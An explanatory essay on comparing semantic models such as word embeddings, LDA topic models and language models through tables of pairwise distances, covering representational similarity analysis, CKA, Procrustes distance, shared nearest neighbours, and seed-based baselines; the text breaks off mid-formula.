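# Understanding a Model by Comparing It with Other Models When No Score Can Judge It

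## Models of meaning and tasks without one right answer

A semantic model turns texts, words, images or other meaningful objects into numbers, so that a program can measure how close any two are in meaning. Search engines and chatbots rely on such models, and so do historians, sociologists and literary scholars who have more documents than anyone could read. Developers usually judge a model by a score, such as the share of test cases it gets right, but some tasks have no agreed answers to score against. For example, two careful readers can sort the same thousand album reviews into different groups without either making a mistake, so no score can settle whether a model has sorted them well. One way to understand a model used for such a task is to train other models on the same data and look at where their results differ.

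### How words and texts become numbers

The simplest semantic models count words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, explain the idea with a vegetable. Someone who has never met the word "ongchoi", but reads that people sauté it with garlic and eat it over rice, will guess that it is something like spinach, because "spinach" turns up in the same company. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. To apply it, a program goes through a large collection of text and counts how often each word appears within a few places of every other word. These are some of the counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

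| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a representation, the list of numbers the model uses for a word. A relation measure gives the distance or similarity between two rows. The most common choice is the cosine, cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|). The numerator multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the rows, because otherwise frequent words, which have large counts everywhere, would seem similar to everything. For these three columns, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

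Counting over a whole vocabulary produces rows with tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. The embeddings in common use are much shorter lists, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which a program learns. The word2vec software of 2013 learns them by guessing which words are neighbours. For a target word such as "apricot", it takes the words around it in real text ("jam", "tablespoon") as true neighbours and draws a few others at random from the vocabulary ("aardvark", "Tolstoy") as false ones. Every word starts with two lists of random numbers, one for its role as target and one for its role as neighbour. The program multiplies the target list of one word by the neighbour list of the other, entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the total x into a probability that the words are neighbours, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It then gradually adjusts the lists so that true neighbours get a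 higher probability and false ones a lower probability. After training, the researcher keeps only the lists, which serve as the embeddings.

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, compute a separate list of numbers for each occurrence of a word, so "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device get different lists. One common way to get a single embedding for a whole text is to average its lists.

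Anyone who trains a model must first make many decisions, and each can change which objects end up close together. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment in which Levy and Goldberg varied how many words on either side of a word counted as its neighbours. With two words on each side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were the names of other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". Whether Hogwarts is closer to another school or to its own headmaster depends on what the comparison is for.

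Latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, works on whole documents. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, described it as a model of how a collection of texts might have come about. A topic, in LDA, is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A genetics topic gives high probability to "gene" and "dna" and almost none to "contract". All documents share the same topics and mix them in different proportions. The imaginary recipe for writing a document runs as follows:

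1. Choose the document's topic proportions, for instance 50% genetics, 30% evolutionary biology and 20% data analysis.
2. For each word position, pick a topic at random according to those proportions.
3. Pick a word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in document d, and β(k,w) is the probability of word w in topic k. The probability that a given word in document d is w is the sum of θ(d,k) × β(k,w) over all topics. If "gene" has a probability of 0.04 in the genetics topic and 0 in the other two, about one word in fifty in the example document will be "gene".

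To fit the model, the program works backwards from the words alone to topics and proportions that could plausibly have produced them. An exact calculation would have to sum over every possible assignment of words to topics, and there are far too many, so programs approximate. Blei (2012), in *Probabilistic topic models*, fitted LDA to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, without giving the program labels or information about biology. For an article about how many genes an organism needs to survive, the program gave substantial weight to only a handful of topics. The most probable words in one included "genome" and "dna", and those in another included "species" and "organisms". Blei set the number of topics in advance rather than estimating it from the data, using 100 for *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*.

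### Scores as stand-ins for usefulness

*The Differential Meaning of Models* (Stine and Deitrick, 2025) compares a semantic model to a thermometer. If a room is cold, then cool, then hot, the thermometer's readings should rise in that order, and the gap between cold and cool should be smaller than the gap between either of them and hot. Similarly, the purpose of a semantic model is to have internal distances that match relations among the things it measures. People can check a thermometer's readings by other means, but it is much less clear how they could check a model of reviews or scriptures.

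The usual substitute is a proxy performance measure, a score that stands in for a model's value to its user. A classifier, which sorts items into categories, is often scored by accuracy, the share of examples held out from training on which its output matches the label. A topic model may be scored by held-out likelihood, the probability it gives to documents it was not trained on, although experiments have found that this score can conflict with people's judgement of the topics. For word embeddings, researchers often check whether the model's similarities rise and fall with people's ratings of word pairs.

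Even the last of these, which uses human judgement directly, involves a choice about which kind of meaning to test. Jurafsky and Martin describe two sets of human ratings. SimLex-999 measures similarity, as between a cup and a mug, and deliberately leaves out relatedness, as between a cup and coffee. WordSim-353 separates the two less strictly. The choice of test therefore partly determines which embedding scores best. For example, an embedding that puts Hogwarts near other schools has an advantage on a test like SimLex-999 over one that puts it near Dumbledore.

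Scores are still useful. Jurafsky and Martin say the most important test of an embedding is whether it improves a system that performs a real task. This is a sound test wherever people can agree on what counts as an improvement.

### Two classifiers and one theory of religion

Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *Semiotic Complexity and Its Epistemological Implications for Modeling Culture*, use a thought experiment about two classifiers to show where the agreement ends. The first classifier labels a text as English or Mandarin. The second labels texts, all in the same language, as religious or not religious. The two tasks are formally the same. Each needs texts with yes-or-no labels, and a researcher would normally report accuracy for both.

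For the first classifier, the figure means roughly what it seems to mean, because anyone who reads either language can check the labels and there is little to dispute. For the second, somebody had to decide what counts as religion before labeling anything. In Stine and Deitrick's example, a description of prayers to a deity is labeled "religious", and a description of a sports fan's rituals before a match is labeled "not religious". Those labels fit theories that define religion by gods and prayer, but not theories that also count ritual attempts to influence events.

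Scholars do disagree about what counts as a religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* separates substantive definitions, which require belief in a special kind of reality, from functional ones, which look at the role a practice plays in people's lives. The anthropologist Edward Tylor's 1871 definition of religion as "belief in spiritual beings" is substantive. The sociologist Émile Durkheim's 1912 definition is functional, and treats religion as any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community. Fandom can count as a religion under a functional definition. In *The Elementary Forms of Sports Fandom*, Serazio applied Durkheim to supporters of the Philadelphia Phillies, the baseball team that won the World Series in 2008, after watching games with them in bars and joining the victory parade. In Serazio's reading, the team's logo has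 the same role as Durkheim's totem, the emblem through which a clan worships its own unity.

The definitions also disagree in the other direction. A Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits believes in spiritual beings, but according to the encyclopedia, Durkheim would class this as magic. By the same reasoning, a fan who performs a lucky routine alone at home may be more like the villager than like the crowd at the parade. So changing the theory would reclassify only some of the sports texts, along with some of the texts about spirits.

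Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, and labels based on Tylor differ from labels based on Durkheim on 150 of them. A classifier that reproduces every one of Tylor's labels scores 100% against those labels and 85% against Durkheim's. High accuracy on the religion task therefore shows agreement with the theory of religion behind the labels, but gives no support to that theory. Blei's essay *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities* makes the general point that a model of texts built on a theory cannot be evidence for that theory, because the theory is already one of the model's assumptions.

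A closer look at the results can partly reveal the theory. Dobson (2023), in *On reading and interpreting black box deep neural networks*, grants that accuracy and related metrics can help researchers find categories that a model confuses and borderline cases in the data. But Dobson objects that these metrics don't show how the model reached a prediction or which features of the text contributed to it. In the religion example, the classifier marks the fan's rituals as not religious, which matches the label and counts as correct, so a researcher who reads through the list of errors won't find the case there.

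A researcher could still state a definition, label the texts by it, and report accuracy relative to that definition. The resulting figure would be meaningful, and Stine and Deitrick do not ask anyone to give up such measures. They ask researchers to treat a measure as one interpretive choice among several, and to justify it on grounds outside the measure itself. But this approach only works for someone who already knows which definition to use and can apply it to thousands of texts. It is less helpful to someone using a model to find out how a collection of texts is organized, and least helpful with a method like LDA, which does not use labels.

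### Differences between signs, and someone to read them

Stine and Deitrick say the two tasks differ in what they call semiotic complexity, after semiotics, the study of signs. It is the degree to which something's meaning varies with the reader's interpretive viewpoint, the assumptions and purposes that decide what counts as a correct reading. It is low for the border between English and Mandarin and high for the border between religion and everything else. In translation, it is low for "hello" and high for the *Zhuangzi*, a classical Chinese text whose translator has to choose between readings on every page. The kind of data doesn't indicate how high it is, since all of these examples are text. Stine and Deitrick give no formula for semiotic complexity, so a researcher has to judge it from knowledge of the subject. Persistent disagreement among well-informed people labelling the same texts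 would be one sign that it is high.

Their approach draws on two founders of semiotics. The first is the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. Two colleagues assembled the book after his death from his own notes and those of his students, as the linguist Joseph recounts. Saussure held that the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary. An ox is *bœuf* on one side of a border and *Ochs* on the other, and neither sound suits the animal better. Since the sound does not fix a word's value, he argued, the other words in the language must. French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English has "sheep" and "mutton". "Sheep" therefore has a narrower meaning than *mouton*, because "mutton" covers the meat.

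Similarly, a row of numbers in a semantic model, such as 5, 1,683, 1,670 for "digital", gives no information about the word until it is compared with other rows. Stine and Deitrick therefore treat the meaning of a set of objects in a model as the whole pattern of relations between them. This is a working assumption about models, and it leaves open whether human meaning involves anything more.

Saussure's idea explains how a pattern of differences can carry meaning, but not why the same texts should support several patterns. Stine and Deitrick turn to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to explain this. He defined a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* illustrates his account with a molehill on a lawn. The molehill is the sign and the mole is its object. Peirce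 added a third part, the interpretant, which is roughly the understanding someone forms of the connection between the two. Without it, the molehill signifies nothing. In the same way, a description of fans singing in the street may stand for religion to a follower of Durkheim and for a night out to a follower of Tylor.

Stine and Deitrick suggest that a semantic model acts as a mechanical version of Peirce's "somebody". The comparison is a stretch, because people read with purposes and a model has none of its own. They accept this, but argue that the training goal set by the model's designers serves as an external purpose. The method doesn't depend on the comparison. It requires only that each model produces one arrangement of the objects, and that this arrangement depends on modelling decisions as well as on the texts.

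They propose treating models as Saussure treated words, by training several on the same data, recording how each one relates the same objects, and describing each model by how its relations differ from those of the others. Stine and Deitrick later did this with LDA and a collection of album reviews. The two lists of neighbours for "Hogwarts" are a small example. We can compare them without deciding which is correct, and the comparison shows that the model with the narrower window groups things of the same kind, while the one with the wider window groups things from the same story.

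## Turning each model into a table of distances and comparing the tables

Two short lists of neighbours were enough to compare the "Hogwarts" models on a single word. To compare whole models, a researcher needs a record of how each one arranges many objects, and a way to say how much two such records differ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of objects that every model can represent, such as a thousand album reviews.
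2. Get each model's representation of every object.
3. Within each model, apply a relation measure to every pair of objects. The resulting distances form the model's distance table.
4. Calculate a structural distance, a number for how much two models' tables or representations differ.

### From representations to distances

Most models represent more than one kind of object, so a researcher has to choose one kind and use it for all the models. Stine and Deitrick give the example of a matrix of word counts with one row for each document and one column for each word. A researcher can compare either the rows, which describe documents by the words in them, or the columns, which describe words by the documents they occur in. If a second model compresses the matrix from 20,000 columns to 100, the result still has one row per document, so the researcher can compare the two models on documents.

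Cosine distance, 1 − cos(v, w), then measures the relation between two rows v and w. It is small when the rows point in nearly the same direction. The distance between "digital" and "information" in the Wikipedia counts is 0.004.

LDA describes a document by its topic proportions, which add up to 1. For lists of this kind, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If two documents have proportions p and q, the calculation starts from their average, m = (p + q)/2:

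JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) log₂(q(k)/m(k))

The sums run over all topics k, and a topic with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 when two documents have identical topic proportions and 1 when they have no topic in common.

These two relation measures can rank the same documents differently. In the table below, the first document has the topic mixture from the LDA recipe, and the last two columns give each document's distance from the first document.

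| | Genetics | Evolutionary biology | Data analysis | Cosine distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First document | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Second document | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Third document | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The second document is closer to the first by cosine distance, but the third is closer by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which rises sharply when a topic disappears altogether, as data analysis does in the second document. Neither ranking is a mistake. Stine and Deitrick compare a representation to exposed film and a relation measure to the way a photographer develops it, which can produce different pictures from the same film.

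They write the whole operation as one formula, which they call the structural map:

f(S | θR, d) = { d(θR[sᵢ], θR[sⱼ]) : sᵢ, sⱼ ∈ S, i ≠ j }

S is the set of objects, R is the original data, and θ is everything the researcher does to the data to produce the representation. θR[sᵢ] is the representation of object i, and d is the relation measure. In words, the structure a model gives to a set of objects is the collection of distances between all pairs of them.

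θ usually stands for a series of modelling decisions. Even plain word counts involve converting the text to lower case, splitting it into words, dropping very common words such as "the", and counting the rest. If two models differ in only one decision, any difference between their tables must come from that decision. The choice of training data can be one of these decisions. A researcher could train one model on jazz reviews and another on rap reviews, have both represent the same rock reviews, and see how much the training data changes the distances between them.

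### Why models of different sizes become comparable

An LDA model with 5 topics describes each review with 5 numbers, and one with 1,000 topics uses 1,000, so we can't compare the models by subtracting one list from the other. Two models with 5 topics each are not directly comparable either, because their topics have no fixed order and may divide up the material differently.

The distance table avoids this problem because its size depends only on the number of objects. If the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i, then n objects have n(n − 1)/2 distances. For 1,000 reviews, that is 499,500 distances, however many topics the model has. Each distance corresponds to the distance between the same two reviews in every other model's table.

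The disadvantage is that the table leaves out what the dimensions were. Two topic models can have topics that look quite different and still place the documents at the same distances from one another. Stine and Deitrick count such models as equivalent, though only for those documents and that relation measure. This is reasonable if the researcher wants to know how the models organize the reviews. A researcher who plans to interpret the topics would need to compare those as well.

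### Representational similarity analysis

The idea of comparing distances instead of dimensions came up in the 1990s, in a dispute about whether two minds, or two neural networks, can have the same concepts. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are similar when they occupy nearby positions in a network's space of activations, the numbers its units produce in response to an input. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within the same space. To know whether two networks have the same space, one would have to know whether their dimensions mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

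Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match, as long as the points have the same distances from each other. To show this, they trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of 12 light readings from across the visible spectrum. Some networks received the readings as decimal numbers, some as binary digits, and some as bumps of activity spread over several units. A fourth group received only the sample's serial number. After training, Laakso and Cottrell calculated the distances between all the samples in each network's hidden layer (the layer between input and output) and correlated these distances across networks.

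Networks that received the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Across the decimal, binary and bump codes, the correlations were above 0.8. Some of this agreement came from the inputs, since distances in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with distances in the other two before any training. Input similarity explains less of the agreement for serial numbers, which were almost uncorrelated with the other codes. Networks trained on them still ended up with correlations only somewhat lower than the rest. However, the samples were in colour order, so a serial number did carry some information about colour. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which pushed them towards similar arrangements.

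Neuroscientists faced a practical version of the same problem. A computer model of vision has artificial units, while a brain scan has voxels, small blocks of tissue whose activity the scanner measures, and there is no obvious way to pair them up. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead. A researcher shows the same images to a person and a model, measures how much each one's responses differ between every pair of images, and correlates the two resulting tables. The method also works across species. The review *Representational maps in the brain* (2024) describes how Kriegeskorte and coworkers applied it to brain scans of people and recordings from single neurons in monkeys, taken as both looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects.

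According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), such a table shows which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes and which it plays down. A researcher wants to know the same thing about a model of reviews. Neuroscientists often test a model by how closely its table matches the table from a brain region, which serves as the standard. A researcher studying reviews has no such standard and can only compare the models' tables with each other.

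### Four documents in three models

A small example shows what such a comparison can reveal. Three models each represent four documents, A to D, which gives six distances per model:

| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The simplest way to compare two rows is the Pearson correlation. If x(i) and y(i) are the two models' distances for pair i, and x̄ and ȳ are the models' average distances, then

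r = Σ (x(i) − x̄)(y(i) − ȳ) / √( Σ (x(i) − x̄)² × Σ (y(i) − ȳ)² )

A pair of documents raises the correlation if both models place the two documents closer together than average, or both place them farther apart. It lowers the correlation if one model places them closer together than average and the other places them farther apart. The average distance is about 0.58 in all three rows.

Models 1 and 3 have a correlation of about 0.97. Both put A near B and C near D, and their only differences are of 0.1, on four of the six distances. Models 1 and 2 have a correlation of about −0.44. Model 2 puts A near C and B near D, so AB, AC, BD and CD all fall on opposite sides of the average in the two models. Both models put A far from D and B far from C, but the other four pairs outweigh this similarity. Models 2 and 3 differ on the same four pairs and have a correlation of about −0.34, which is slightly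 less negative mainly because Model 3 puts B and D a little closer together than Model 1 does.

Suppose A, B, C and D are album reviews. A and B are about jazz albums, and C and D are about rap albums. A and C are favourable, and B and D are hostile. Models 1 and 3 then group the reviews by genre, and Model 2 groups them by verdict. All three models place A far from D and B far from C because the reviews in each pair differ in both genre and verdict.

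The example also shows why it matters which documents are close to each other. All three rows contain the same six numbers in a different order, and swapping A and D in Model 1 gives the table of Model 2. A researcher who compared only the average or spread of the distances would find no difference between the models.

Correlation also misses some differences between tables, because it stays the same if you multiply all the distances in a table by a positive number or add a constant to them. Suppose a fourth model gave the distances 0.41, 0.48, 0.49, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.42. Its correlation with Model 1 would be exactly 1, although it places all the documents at nearly equal distances from each other. Rank correlation, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues used to compare their tables, disregards even more, because it uses only the order of the distances from smallest to largest.

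### Other structural distances

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to correlation. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts them partly by which changes to a representation leave the score the same. Those changes are the main thing to know about a measure, because anyone who uses it is in effect treating them as meaningless.

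**Procrustes distance** works on the representations directly. R and R′ are two models' matrices, with one row for each object, and Q is any rotation or reflection:

Procrustes(R, R′) = minimum over Q of ‖RQ − R′‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If one model places its documents along a line from left to right and another places them from bottom to top with the same spacing, a quarter turn makes them coincide and the distance is zero. When one matrix has fewer columns, the researcher can add columns of zeros. With the basic formula, the distance also depends on differences in overall size and position, so many researchers remove these beforehand by subtracting each column's average and scaling the matrices to the same total size.

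Stine and Deitrick apply Procrustes distance to the distance tables themselves, written as square matrices in which every pair appears twice. In the example, this gives about 1.8 between Models 1 and 2 and less than 0.3 between Models 1 and 3, without any scaling. However, Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that it makes no sense to treat rotation as harmless when the axes already have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Each column of a distance table has a fixed meaning because it gives the distances to one particular document, so rotating the columns could hide a real difference between two models.

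**Centred kernel alignment**, or CKA, compares tables of similarities. In the usual version, the similarity of two objects is the product of their rows, entry by entry, added up. The researcher centres each table by subtracting the row average and column average from every entry and adding back the overall average. If K and K′ are the centred tables, then

CKA = Σ K(i,j) K′(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² × Σ K′(i,j)² )

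CKA applies the same cosine formula to whole tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Rotating, shifting or evenly enlarging a representation doesn't change the score, but stretching it in only one direction does.

**Shared nearest neighbours** uses only the objects closest to each object. N(i) is the set of the k objects nearest to object i in one model, N′(i) is the same for the other model, and n is the number of objects:

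shared neighbours = Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / (k × n)

The result is the average share of neighbours on which the two models agree. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or on how either model arranges everything beyond them. A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct objects in the two lists combined.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compare nearest neighbours in two large language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. In each model, they found the ten nearest neighbours of an internet text about a series on ice climbing, out of 2,047 other texts. Layer 10 of the Llama model and layer 20 of the Gemma model shared seven of the ten, a score of 0.7 for this text. The Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or about 0.54.

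The shared neighbours had little to do with climbing. They included a quiz about a baking show and a report on a Swedish prosecutor, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. High agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they have picked up what a reader would call the subject of a text. Later in the networks, layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma had six neighbours in common, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama had none. Anyone comparing neural networks has to choose which layer to use, and here that choice made more difference than which company's model was used.

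For the four documents, the measures give these scores:

| | Correlation of tables | CKA | Shared nearest neighbour (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Models 1 and 2 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Models 2 and 3 | −0.34 | 0.28 | 0 |

CKA needs coordinates, which the example doesn't supply, so the scores here come from points whose squared distances equal the numbers in the tables. Model 2 is the outlier on all three measures. For Models 1 and 2, though, correlation is negative while CKA is positive, because CKA also counts each document's similarity to itself, where the models agree closely. Those entries add 0.36 to the score, and the entries for different documents subtract 0.14.

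The neighbour score depends heavily on k. With two neighbours instead of one, the score for Models 1 and 2 rises from 0 to 0.75. Each document has only three possible neighbours, so any two lists of two must share at least one. This effect is much smaller with thousands of documents, but a researcher should still try more than one value of k.

None of these measures suits a model that only sorts objects into groups. Researchers can compare two groupings with a measure called variation of information.

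### When the measures disagree

In the small example, the same model is the odd one out under every measure. With real networks, the choice of measure can change the conclusion, and several recent studies have tested how often this happens.

Such a test is difficult to design because nobody knows, independently of the measures, how similar two networks are. For *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks whose similarity they could partly control. In one of their six tests, they trained some networks on correct labels and others on labels that were partly or entirely random. A network that memorizes random labels should learn something different from one that learns real categories, so a good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. They used tests like this on 24 measures, with models of text, images and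 graphs (sets of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other).

No measure was best everywhere. Averaged over all the tests, CKA came first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. The random-label test results for two networks show how much the ranking can shift. A score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

| | BERT, a language model, on film reviews | ResNet18, an image model, on photographs |
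|---|---|---|
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Aligned cosine similarity rotates one representation to fit the other, as in Procrustes distance, and then averages the cosines between matching rows. It performed nearly perfectly on BERT and poorly on ResNet18, while the measure based on shared neighbours showed the reverse pattern.

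Even a small change in how the representations are prepared can matter this much. The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale the representations to a common size. For one graph model, Klabunde and colleagues checked whether networks with more similar representations also made more similar predictions. The correlation was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it.

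All of these tests use classifiers, so the benchmark doesn't show which measure is best for models of reviews or scriptures. It also depends on an assumption about what the networks learned. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks performed as intended, but acknowledge they could not fully control what happened inside them. The results are still strong evidence against picking a measure out of habit.

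Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a study first released in September 2025, offer a partial explanation of the disagreement. They took 35 image models, all trained on the same collection of photographs, and sorted them into families by design and training method. Some had learned from labelled pictures, for example, and others from pictures without labels. For each measure, they then calculated how clearly it separated the families:

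d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / √( ½ (variance within + variance between) )

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | 1.55 |
| Singular vector canonical correlation | 1.02 |

The top two measures compare tables of distances. The others fit one model's representation to the other's, and those that allow more freedom separate the families less well. Soft matching pairs up individual units, and Procrustes allows any rotation. Linear predictivity uses weighted combinations of one model's units to predict the other's. The canonical correlation methods combine the units of both models to make the two agree as closely as possible.

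Klabunde and colleagues' survey reports an objection to measures that ignore every reversible linear change. When a representation has more columns than there are objects, these measures count almost any two representations as equivalent, which can make them useless. This would apply to a model with 1,000 numbers per document, compared on 200 documents.

The scores in the table from Wu and colleagues show how well each measure finds differences between families of models, which is not the same as how good the measure is overall. If image models of different designs really do hold much of the same information, a measure that finds them similar is correct. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low scores reflect a real similarity or a weakness of the measures. They also combined all seven measures into one, which raised d′ to 12.42. This helps with sorting models into families, but as they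 point out, a researcher who wants to know in what respect two models differ still needs the separate measures.

Another recent dispute, over whether large models are converging, depends on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), correcting for similarity that arises by chance. Most of the trend disappeared under measures such as CKA, which compare the whole arrangement, but a significant agreement between text and image models remained under measures of shared nearest neighbours. The networks agreed on which objects are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

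The same goes for two models of album reviews. If a website uses a model to recommend albums similar to one a reader enjoyed, only the nearest neighbours matter, so the neighbour score is the natural choice. A historian who wants to know how a model organizes a whole collection needs a measure that also includes the large distances, such as the correlation between the tables.

A map of many models requires a true distance. Such a distance is the same in both directions, and if two models are both close to a third, they can't be far from each other. The Transmitter's essay *Mind over metrics* describes this as "the difference between a number and a map". Procrustes distance meets these conditions, but correlation, CKA and shared neighbours in their usual forms do not.

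The choice between suitable measures matters less if they give the same result. Stine and Deitrick found near-perfect agreement between Procrustes distance and correlation on album reviews, though they note that they measured this agreement with correlation, so the check also depended on a modelling decision.

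## Deciding whether a difference is large

Suppose two LDA models of the same album reviews have a Procrustes distance of 0.3. A researcher can't tell from that number alone whether the models organize the reviews similarly or very differently. The researcher also needs to know what distance to expect between models that don't differ in any way that matters to the study, and between models that have nothing in common.

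### Four reference points

A researcher can train the same model again with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights. Everything else stays the same, so any distance between the two copies comes from chance. If a model trained on jazz reviews and a model trained on rap reviews are no farther apart than two such copies, the researcher has no evidence that the training data mattered.

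Stine and Deitrick also compare each model with two artificial tables that contain no information from the texts. One holds random values, and the other holds identical distances. In their work on album reviews, LDA models with 5 topics had an average Procrustes distance of 0.996 from the random tables and 0.995 from the table of identical values, while copies with different seeds were only about 0.33 apart. With 1,000 topics, the distances from the artificial tables fell to 0.92 and 0.88, probably because most reviews have little in common when there are so many topics, so nearly all the distances between them approach the maximum of 1. A researcher therefore has to recalculate these reference points for each kind of model. Correlation doesn't work with the table of identical values, because a table without variation makes the formula divide by zero.

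The last option is to keep both models' real tables and shuffle the objects in one of them, so that the distances for one review are compared with the distances for another. In the earlier example with four reviews, Models 1 and 3 both grouped the reviews by genre, and their correlation was 0.97. Four reviews can be matched between the two tables in 24 ways, only one of which is right. Three of the 23 wrong matchings give a correlation at least as high as the right one, and two of these reach 0.98. So with only four reviews, a correlation of 0.97 could easily be an accident. With 1,000 reviews, there are far too many matchings to try them all, so a program draws a few hundred at random.

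A score well above the shuffled ones shows that two models have something in common, but it takes the retrained copies to show whether they differ by more than chance.

### What a new seed changes

Training with word2vec involves random choices, so two runs on the same text can give a word somewhat different neighbours. Checking this takes little computing power for word embeddings. It takes far more for a language model, because the whole training must be repeated for every new seed, and few groups have done it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 copies of the language model BERT, ten training runs of GPT-2 in two sizes, and ten copies of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

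PolyPythias added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, bringing the total to ten copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the copies trained on the same English documents, but each copy of a given size had a different seed, which changed its starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

Copies of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. To see whether they also gave the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

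κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two copies give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. If every question has four options and the copies choose each option equally often, c is 0.25. A κ of 0.5 then means the copies give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions, a rate their accuracy scores don't show.

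Early in training, when the models had barely begun to learn, agreement was higher, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the copies were all choosing the same wrong answers at that stage.

They also found two outliers among the ten largest models. Both had sudden jumps in training error and ended up with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who had only one of these copies could easily mistake an accident of training for a property of the model, so using several seeds is safer than using two.

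More training data doesn't always make copies more alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied this in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses each input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. If one copy doubles a number during compression and halves it during reconstruction, its output doesn't change. Both versions meet the training goal equally well, so the starting weights decide which one the network learns. Shi and colleagues counted two copies as matching if their CKA was at least 0.99. Without any further constraint, none of 48 pairs matched, however many examples they learned from. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made copies match reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. The distance between seeds therefore depends on how a model is trained, and a researcher can't assume it is small just because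 the model was trained on a lot of data.

### Why unrelated representations can look similar

Two unrelated representations can have a CKA score well above zero. If each of 1,000 objects is given a short list of random numbers, some objects will happen to be close together and others far apart. If the lists are very long, these accidents average out, and all the objects end up at nearly the same distance from one another. Two random representations made of long lists therefore get a high CKA score, because the distances between objects are nearly the same in both.

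Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder, where width is the number of values in a representation. They prove that for normally distributed data with an arbitrarily weak shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as the representations get wider while the number of objects stays the same.

There is an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shufflings, which Shi and colleagues use in their analysis:

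average shuffled CKA = √(P × P′) / (n − 1)

P = (Σ K(i,i))² / Σ K(i,j)²

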